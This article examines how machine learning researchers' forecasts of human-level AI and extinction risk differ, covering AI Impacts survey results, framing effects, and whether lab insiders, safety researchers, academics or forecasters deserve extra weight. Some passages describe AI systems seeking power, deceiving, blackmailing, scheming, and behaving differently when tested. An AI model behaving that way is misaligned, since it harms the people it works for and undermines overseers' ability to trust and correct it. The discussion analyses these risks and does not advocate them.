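# How views on AI risk and timelines differ among machine learning researchers

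## The groups, the questions they are asked, and the overall answers

Machine learning researchers disagree widely about AI timelines, meaning how soon AI systems will be able to do all the work that people do, and about how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. When the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction risk in 2023, the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

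Because opinion is so divided, anyone who wants to defer to the experts has to decide which ones. Some people would give extra weight to staff at the companies that build the largest models, who see results first. Others trust university researchers, who have less money at stake, or people who study AI risk full time, or forecasters with a good record on unrelated subjects. Choosing among these groups requires knowing who belongs to each and exactly what each person answered, and the wording of the questions makes this harder than one might expect.

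### Who counts as which kind of expert

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Commentators usually contrast its staff with university researchers. They also contrast capabilities researchers, who mainly work to make AI systems more able, with safety researchers, who mainly work to reduce their risks. Both kinds work inside and outside frontier labs. Researchers also differ by technical specialty, such as natural language processing, computer vision, robotics or planning. Scaling specialists work on training large general models with more computing power, more data and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

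Researchers can be grouped by employer, by the purpose of their work or by specialty, and each person belongs to a group of each kind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, so Coxon was a frontier-lab employee, a capabilities researcher and a scaling specialist at once. Although his job would probably have suggested that he was relaxed about AI risk, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Because he has resigned, a survey that sorted people by current employer would now put him in a different group.

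Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, and told interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowered the risk, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both are safety researchers at frontier labs, so someone could cite the same two answers as proof that frontier lab staff are worried or that safety researchers are.

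The overlap also matters for large samples. Scaling specialists presumably cluster in frontier labs, because few universities can pay for the computing power. A difference in views between lab staff and professors could therefore come entirely from whether they train very large models rather than from where they work.

### A date, a probability and a ranking

The longest-running source of numbers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, writes in its *FAQ* on methods that she has run the survey four times, in 2016 and then yearly from 2022 to 2024. The respondents have published at leading AI venues, and frontier-lab staff are probably under-represented among them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest analysis of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the latest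 round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The results given here for that round come from a report by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

ESPAI and similar surveys measure three things that commentators often confuse: the year by which respondents think human-level AI has a given chance of being feasible, the probability they assign to a catastrophe, and where they rank catastrophe among the other things that might go wrong with AI.

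A researcher can be alarmed on one of these and calm on another. In the 2024 round, about half of respondents gave extinction or something comparable at least a 10% chance. But when AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, and 77% did for the manipulation of public opinion. The two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals got 46% and 43%. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. These results don't contradict each other, because a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about a harm she already sees every week. Grace and colleagues also concede that a scenario may earn "concern" for being likely or for being terrible,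 and the answers don't show which.

The 2023 respondents made a similar distinction when AI Impacts showed them computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

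### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts defines two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives once machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

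A machine that outperformed most office workers at most office tasks would meet neither of these standards. Answers are very different under a looser definition. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers about "artificial general intelligence", defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% replied that it already exists. The poll is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but it shows how much a timeline can depend on the definition.

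Taken together, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 (Portfolio has 2059), and 2042 in 2024. Most of the shift therefore came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was launched.

No respondent need have named the year 2047, because it comes out of a calculation. Each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs (a gamma distribution), which gives that person's probability $F_i(t)$ that HLMI is feasible by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents,

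$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and read off the year at which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. Other choices are defensible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same data, took the median respondent's probability at each date in place of the mean, and pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers. His even-chance year is 2073. He has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and only moderate confidence in the pooling. His more useful contribution may be the spread: for automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities anywhere from 1% to 60%.

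### How the wording moves the dates

The pooling makes such a difference because the two definitions produced very different dates. In 2023, the even-chance year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. In the 2024 round, the years were 2042 and 2098. The gap has existed since 2016 and is very hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most shortly after it.

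Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Only the full-automation group was first asked when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last. It seems plausible that people give later dates after picturing a surgeon's job, and then a harder one, than after thinking about "tasks" in the abstract, but nobody has shown that this causes the gap. A rougher method, which extrapolated from respondents' estimates of how far their own area had progressed towards human level, gave a median of 19 years, much nearer to the HLMI answers than to the full-automation ones.

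A second framing effect is cleaner because the event stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. AI Impacts split respondents at random. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. If respondents had settled forecasts, both methods would produce the same curve. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

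In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said 20 years. The median respondent asked for the chance at 20 years said 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Because respondents were assigned to the formats at random, the two halves held much the same opinions to begin with, so practically the whole difference comes from the format. The published year of 2047 combines answers from both formats, and neither is obviously the right one. A researcher's "timeline" is evidently less definite than a single year suggests.

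### The extinction questions

ESPAI's key phrase for catastrophe is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Press reports often shorten this to extinction, but the phrase also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their say in what happens. The term "extinction-level outcome" is shorthand for both outcomes.

In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions based on that phrase. Nearly everyone also answered a question about the long-run impact of HLMI. They assumed it would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares come from Grace and colleagues.

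| Event in the question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome (general question) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes one | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause one within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI, once it exists, has an "extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

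The loss-of-control row should not be higher than the general one, because any future in which humans fail to control AI and die out as a result is also a future in which AI advances caused extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but naming a specific route to extinction may have made it seem more likely. The final row has the lowest mean of the four, although assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, raise the danger. The mean is probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

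The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% is a smaller change than it looks. Because respondents favor round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%.

The same caution applies to the change over time. On the general question, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the 2024 round, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier. The median doubled but the mean rose by only about two points, so it would be badly misleading to say that researchers' estimate of extinction risk has doubled. The mean is well above the median in both years because a minority of respondents give very high numbers. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 26% put the chance at 25% or more.

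### Comparing one group with another

Public statements by individual researchers are nearly useless for comparing groups, for the same reasons. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade and has no such condition. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changes his time frame to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten.

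The same difficulty arises when a survey question is a slightly changed version of another survey's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from ESPAI's general one. The median answer before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the new question added the word "unimpeded", respondents picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and the polls were separated by more than two years of AI progress. It is impossible to tell how much each of these differences contributed to the 45-point gap.

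*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The answer format alone shifted the HLMI date by 17 years, asking about occupations rather than tasks shifted it by about 70, and it moved by 13 years in the fourteen months between one survey and the next. A difference of that size between lab staff and professors therefore means little unless both groups answered the same question at the same date. A single ESPAI round allows such a comparison, but with smaller samples. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, 1,714 answered about HLMI, roughly half of them in each format, and any one employer or subfield accounts for only a small part of that half.

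## The case for trusting those closest to the question: frontier builders and safety researchers

There are two main arguments for trusting the people closest to the problem. Some people give extra weight to frontier-lab staff because they see evidence that outsiders don't. Others favour safety researchers because they have spent years on how advanced AI could go wrong. The choice between these arguments matters because an engineer who does pretraining at a frontier lab has plenty of private evidence but may never have spent a week on how advanced AI could go wrong.

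### What frontier builders see first

The best-known version of the builders' claim is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that only "a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs" understood what was about to happen. He called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected machines far smarter than people by the end of the decade. In the series' closing essay, *Parting Thoughts*, he added that he could more or less name the computing cluster a company would use to train such a system, the rough mix of algorithms, and the people who would matter.

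Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar argument in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that "powerful AI" may be only one or two years away and will very probably arrive within a few. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do any job a person could do remotely. This is an easier target than HLMI because it doesn't require physical work. Part of his case rests on public evidence that AI systems have improved steadily for a decade as companies used more computing power. But he also appeals to what he has seen "from within Anthropic" and to how the next few months of models are shaping up. He says AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and is already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models, though outsiders can't easily check how large the speed-up is.

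Put as an argument, the claim runs:

1. Unreleased models, internal tests, failed training runs and company plans are good evidence about how fast AI will improve.
2. Frontier-lab staff have this evidence months before anyone else.
3. People with more of the relevant evidence usually make better forecasts.
4. So frontier-lab staff deserve extra weight on AI timelines.

Some past cases support the second premise. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collects examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide a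 training budget between a larger model and more data, and Shlegeris says that knowing them would have helped him predict AI progress.

Failed training runs may be an even better example, because companies have little reason to announce them. Late in 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, list some possible explanations. The training runs might have failed for technical reasons, or the new models might have been barely better than GPT-4, in which case the companies could have dropped them or still been trying to improve them. A technical fault suggests a short delay, whereas a model that is barely better despite much more computing power suggests that the whole approach is nearing its limits. Outsiders had to guess which explanation was right,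 while some of the companies' staff presumably knew.

### How much a head start is worth

One objection is that a few months' head start is too short to justify much deference. Shlegeris tries to measure the head start by comparing a job at a frontier lab, with its access to private information, to a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. He would value the two equally, as ways of learning things that help make AI go well, if *n* were about two and a half. He says that lab staff he has asked typically give similar figures.

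He has several reasons for putting it so low. Employees see their own company's secrets but not its competitors', and companies keep some information from their own staff. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Insiders can also misjudge their own products. Shlegeris says ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it.

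Shlegeris admits that his estimate is a guess, and it is about himself, an unusually well-connected person who talks to lab researchers all the time and hears a good deal of gossip. A professor of computer vision with no contacts at Anthropic would presumably gain a lot more than two and a half months from a job there. Shlegeris is also asking what would help him reduce risk, which isn't quite the same as what would improve a forecast.

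Even a somewhat larger advantage would be small next to these disagreements. Narayanan and his co-authors put it at "at most a few months", which they consider minor for a three-year forecast. Two and a half months is about 7% of three years. Most of what Aschenbrenner's few hundred people knew in June 2024 must also be public or obsolete by now, so anyone who still disagrees with them in October 2026 must have some reason other than lacking that information. Narayanan and colleagues point out that insiders used to warn that others would worry too if they knew what insiders knew. When whistleblowers came forward, they revealed new facts about how OpenAI handled safety, but they were mostly speculating, like everyone else, about the dangers of the models themselves.

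Aschenbrenner's essay supports this reply. He says he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. His forecast for 2027 extends trends in the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms, each of which he thinks improves by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they give a tenfold gain every year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He then adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. Anyone can do this calculation. People who reject his conclusion mostly doubt that the trends will continue, or that they lead to human-level AI, and he offers no private evidence to settle either doubt. When he praises the few hundred for having "trusted the trendlines", he means their judgement about evidence that everybody had. That may be a good reason to listen to those particular people,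 but it doesn't justify listening to someone because she works at OpenAI.

Defenders of the builders can appeal to hands-on experience, which is a stronger argument than access to secret facts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that reading everything inside a lab would teach you less than running your own experiments there. If that's right, the builders' main advantage is a feel for what tends to work, which doesn't leak or go out of date in ten weeks. But outsiders can't inspect that feel, and another comment there suggests that it can mislead, since employees who are sure their company has the answer to a problem may ignore outside research on it.

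The size of the head start also depends on how fast AI is advancing. If Amodei is right that powerful AI could be a year away, a head start of two and a half months is about a fifth of the time left. Shlegeris expects the gap to grow if one company pulls clearly ahead, because it could then use its best models for its own research and delay releasing them. Private information would therefore matter most if AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner and Amodei predict. But an outsider would have to accept their timelines first to use that as a reason to defer to them about timelines.

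### What safety researchers have studied

A researcher may know when a system will arrive but not what it will do. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AI developers "don't understand the inner workings of the devices they create". Amodei concedes much of this, saying that training an AI system is closer to growing something than to building it, and is "more an art than a science". Someone can be very good at training larger models without having any idea how they would behave if they had real power.

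Amodei summarises one of safety researchers' central arguments, although he disagrees with its conclusion. The argument is that developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining more power over the environment helps with nearly all of them. So the model may learn either to want power for itself or to reason its way towards power whenever it gets a task. It would then seek power in the real world, at people's expense. Building today's models doesn't show whether each step of this argument holds for much more capable ones. Testing them may not show it either, because models can behave differently in different circumstances, and Amodei accepts that a dangerous tendency might not appear during testing.

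The safety researchers' claim, then, is this:

1. Whether highly advanced AI would cause a catastrophe depends on questions that building current systems does not answer.
2. Safety researchers have spent years on those questions, and most other AI researchers have not.
3. Long study of a question usually improves people's judgement about it.
4. So safety researchers deserve extra weight on catastrophic risk.

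*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a "substantial body of work" on the dangers of AI, built up over decades. Some testimony suggests that other researchers haven't given the subject much thought. In the New Scientist article *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls assuming that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher had come to believe that the main reasons were cultural and historical. This is the impression of one person who was already worried, but it shows why a safety researcher might not be swayed by a colleague in computer vision who isn't worried.

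The AI Impacts post *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* makes a narrower version of the point. Some AI researchers had dismissed public fears about mass unemployment and about AI ruling over people. The post's author wasn't too concerned about disagreeing with them, because the relevant social scientists don't seem to regard these questions about social consequences as settled. But this argument also counts against trusting safety researchers. Most of them aren't social scientists either, and a catastrophe depends on how governments and companies react as well as on what a model does.

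### Whether anyone has checked the arguments

Specialists' long study of a question is a much weaker reason to trust them if nobody competent has tried to prove them wrong. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the risk seriously but made this complaint in a 2020 interview. According to the institute's summary, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much effort people were basing on them. Apart from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, he found very little writing on how an AI accident could end humanity. Very few sceptical experts had engaged fully with the case and written out their objections. He found newer arguments plausible but hard to evaluate, because nobody had yet set them out at length.

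Applying all of this to the field in 2026 would be unfair. The literature has grown a great deal, and Amodei's essay is a detailed objection from someone who knows the technology well. Safety researchers also disagree with one another. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the standard views than he and his colleagues had expected. This disagreement weakens the charge of groupthink, but it also makes deference harder, because someone who decides to trust safety researchers still has to choose which ones.

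Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask for deference. When experts disagree, they tell readers, "you've just got to evaluate the arguments". This is sensible advice for anyone with the time, and readers who can follow it don't need to know who has studied the arguments longest. But it doesn't help other readers decide whom to believe.

### Where the two claims conflict

It might seem possible to accept both claims by giving each group its own question. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by some year $T$ is

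$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T) = P(\text{powerful AI by } T) \times P(\text{catastrophe by } T \mid \text{powerful AI by } T).$$

Frontier builders would estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and safety researchers would estimate whether people would survive it. A pretraining engineer could then be an excellent source on the first question and no better than other researchers on the second.

Many builders would reject this division of labour. Amodei thinks that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. His main example is the power-seeking argument, which he says rests on an unstated assumption that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He still regards misaligned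 AI as a real risk, but he denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. Aschenbrenner credits the "doomers" with foresight but criticises them more harshly, saying their thinking has lost touch with "the empirical realities of deep learning".

Safety writers answer that Amodei has misdescribed their work. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response published on LessWrong, maintains that what he calls a hidden assumption is a conclusion people have carefully argued for. The underlying disagreement is about how much the behaviour of today's models reveals about much more capable ones. If it reveals a lot, daily experience with models is evidence about the second factor as well, and a theorist who lacks it is at a disadvantage. If more capable systems will behave in new ways, for example because they can tell when someone is testing them, that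 experience could make builders overconfident.

Shlegeris thinks the most important private information concerns safety: how companies train models to behave well, what problems tend to come up, how companies deal with them, and how they prevent misuse. He says some lab employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk because of such information, while others say it made little difference. If he is right, a safety researcher inside a frontier lab, such as Hubinger or Nanda, has both the private evidence and the years of study. An independent safety researcher may lack the private evidence, and a pretraining engineer may lack the years of study and, if the company keeps its teams apart, some of the most relevant private evidence too.

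### What either group would have to prove

Giving a group's views extra weight matters only if its answers differ from everyone else's on the same question, and is justified only if the difference comes from what the group knows. Safety researchers may have chosen the field because they were already worried, just as believers are probably more likely to specialise in the philosophy of religion. The builders' explanation can be partly tested. If private evidence explains their shorter timelines, outsiders' estimates should move towards theirs a few months later, as that evidence becomes public. A gap that persists for years would need a different explanation.

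If those closest to the question know more, their predictions should also be more accurate. This is easier to check for the builders, because their claims about the next few years come with dates. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI has advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he was less sure that he would have predicted how far it would get in coding. His memory of his own expectations is weak evidence, and dated forecasts are better. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, roughly as one would expect if his knowledge was mainly technical.

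Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the same way, because nobody would be left to do it if it came true, and survival is compatible with the risk having been 10% or even 50%. Safety researchers therefore have to rely on predictions about earlier developments. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown, and researchers who warned of these in advance deserve some credit. They deserve more if they specified which systems would behave this way, and under what conditions, before anyone had seen it happen.

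## The case for trusting those further away: academics, the wider field and forecasters

Working at a frontier lab may give people better evidence about AI, but it can also make them worse at judging it. Lab employees often hold shares in the company, work with people who have made the same bet on scaling, and rarely have their forecasts scored. People who distrust lab employees for these reasons tend to turn to university researchers, the wider research community, or trained forecasters.

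### Researchers without a stake in the labs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are probably the best-known defenders of trusting academic outsiders. Narayanan and colleagues consider the labs' head start minor, and they add a "huge and obvious reason" to give insiders' views less weight than other people's. Insiders gain commercially from saying certain things, and have a record of saying them. Their example is Ilya Sutskever. While he worked at OpenAI, which had to raise money, he had a reason to promote scaling. By late 2024 he ran Safe Superintelligence, a startup with much less capital, and he told Reuters that the age of scaling was over. The example shows little beyond a motive, because he may also have changed his mind honestly after several labs ran into trouble with larger models.

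Independence also matters for checking what the labs report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public chatbot ranking but released a substantially different one. An academic with no ties to either company can criticize such practices without risking her job.

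Academics may also know more about approaches that the labs have neglected. According to the same review, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it and the capacity to plan. He would rather build systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world. But LeCun made this case while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, so researchers in industry can also reject the scaling bet. He also has a professional stake in his alternative.

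Narayanan and Kapoor base their case in *AI as Normal Technology* on how technologies spread. They compare AI to electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian visions, which they say "treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (outline reproduced by Stephens, *AI as Normal Technology*). Part of their reasoning is that products lag behind capabilities and adoption lags behind products. Narayanan and colleagues point out that web technology had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but developers needed another ten or twenty years to realise the potential of web applications.

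This lag doesn't count against an early date for HLMI, which doesn't depend on adoption, but another of Narayanan's arguments does count against an early date. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. On this view, developers have to test a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent in real conditions so that it can learn from its failures. Collecting that data takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Those who expect a fast transformation reply that highly capable systems could solve their own deployment problems, which is hard to test before such systems exist.

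Narayanan and colleagues argue that crude extrapolation of AI trends doesn't need deep technical expertise, and that business and social factors matter at least as much. If so, a computer science professor's technical expertise isn't much reason to give her views extra weight either, and an economist or a historian of technology may be a better guide. Academics also have reputations to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and would presumably be embarrassed if the labs' boldest forecasts came true. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe their position as a worldview, and remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Because they are taking part in the dispute, they can't be neutral judges of it.

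### What outsiders can't see

The main reply to the academics is that they lack access to the largest systems. For example, Narayanan and colleagues write that training on YouTube videos might or might not give models new capabilities, and that they don't know whether anyone has tried it. Probably only Google could try it, because it is unlikely to license the data to competitors.

Some academics share this worry. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, one answered that the "leading edge of research is not in universities", and another that only rich and big organisations could afford the necessary chips. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* quotes both answers. Fewer than one in a hundred respondents raised either subject, but the question asked only for their greatest worry, so many more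 may have shared these concerns.

The labs' advantage is more than a head start of a few months, because some of their evidence may never become public. Academics can study a model once a company releases it, but not the company's records of how much research its AI systems already do. Those records, which include internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, would help outsiders judge whether AI is about to speed up its own development.

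People who have the records can still misinterpret them. In a randomised trial, the evaluation organisation METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may well have reversed the slowdown, but such a large misjudgement is a reason to be wary of lab employees' impressions of their own productivity. The best evidence would come from outsiders running this kind of trial inside the labs.

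### What a wider field adds

The UCL team objects instead that the public hears from too few researchers. The team surveyed 4,260 of them in summer 2024 and concluded that their wide range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The team wrote that some of these people lead AI companies and others are evangelists or self-proclaimed experts.

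The argument about accuracy would be that staff at a few companies around San Francisco know one another, see similar results and may all make the same mistake. Researchers in more than 90 countries answered the UCL survey, and they have seen AI meet many more kinds of obstacle. A specialist in medical imaging knows how slowly hospitals adopt a system that works well in the laboratory, and a roboticist knows how hard it is to build a reliable hand. Industry leaders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade. Progress depended partly on whether societies would tolerate experiments on public roads, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, and car engineers have no special insight into that.

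Some forecasting projects already recruit more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes economists as well as computer scientists and people from industry, Gizmodo reported. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends also bringing in cognitive scientists and historians of technology. But the same review reports that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, which is evidence against the idea that lab staff all think alike.

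The UCL team doesn't claim that its respondents are good forecasters. Karanam says the value of their views lay "not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about the people steering the field. The team also thinks that "distance lends enchantment", and that those closest to the technology, by which it means ordinary AI researchers, are less certain about it. So it is arguing that company leaders aren't the only people close to the technology, more than that people further away should be trusted.

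A broad survey can also give too little weight to the respondents who know most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents have seen the results of the latest training runs. A simple average gives those 50 people 5% of the weight, even on whether the next run will work. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues distinguish two cases in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If forecasters have roughly the same information and differ because of random mistakes, a simple average cancels many of the mistakes. If they have different information, whoever combines the forecasts has to work out who knows what. A broad survey therefore seems more useful for predicting how society will respond to AI than for predicting what a particular model will be able to do.

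### How well subject experts forecast

The case for trained forecasters starts with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring experts' predictions. He recruited about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists and intelligence analysts, and collected some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and often doubted themselves, predicted better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere with great confidence.

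The result about classified information weakens the case for deferring to lab staff because of what they privately know. The result about simple rules counts against some of the labs' critics, since Aschenbrenner also relies on trends. But Tetlock's rules extended past trends in whatever they were predicting, whereas Aschenbrenner has to infer what AI systems will be able to do from the resources that go into them.

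The experts in Tetlock's study easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so it is too strong to cite the study as proof that experts are useless, as people often do. Commentators rarely mention this comparison, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts had no advantage in their own specialties over experts from other fields, but that isn't true on every topic. Tetlock and his co-authors later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. They warn that the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think.

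Politics may be the wrong comparison for AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that experts have predicted the Higgs boson, chemical reactions and astronomical events well. Whether machine learning researchers should be able to forecast human-level AI depends on whether their task is more like these predictions or more like political forecasting.

### Feedback, and a mistaken result about AI experts

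Psychologists have identified conditions under which experts perform well, and quick feedback is one of the most important. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals, meaning that when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) applied a list of such conditions to AI timelines and found that only one clearly favoured the experts, namely that everybody expects some errors. The event is unique, experts disagree about it, and most of them never learn whether they were right. Even a pretraining engineer who gets constant feedback on her experiments gets none on whether HLMI will arrive by 2047.

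How much the daily feedback helps depends on what human-level AI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress through money and hard work, from "insight", which needs new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind but bad at predicting insight. If more computing power and data are enough for human-level AI, the engineer's experience is relevant, because she has watched that process for years. If the field needs a new idea, neither she nor anyone else can know when someone will have it.

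Armstrong and Sotala's more famous result, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, is a mistake. Grace (2016) explained why in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala both agree. They had split 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, but their data had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently misread one that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument, so an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could count as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

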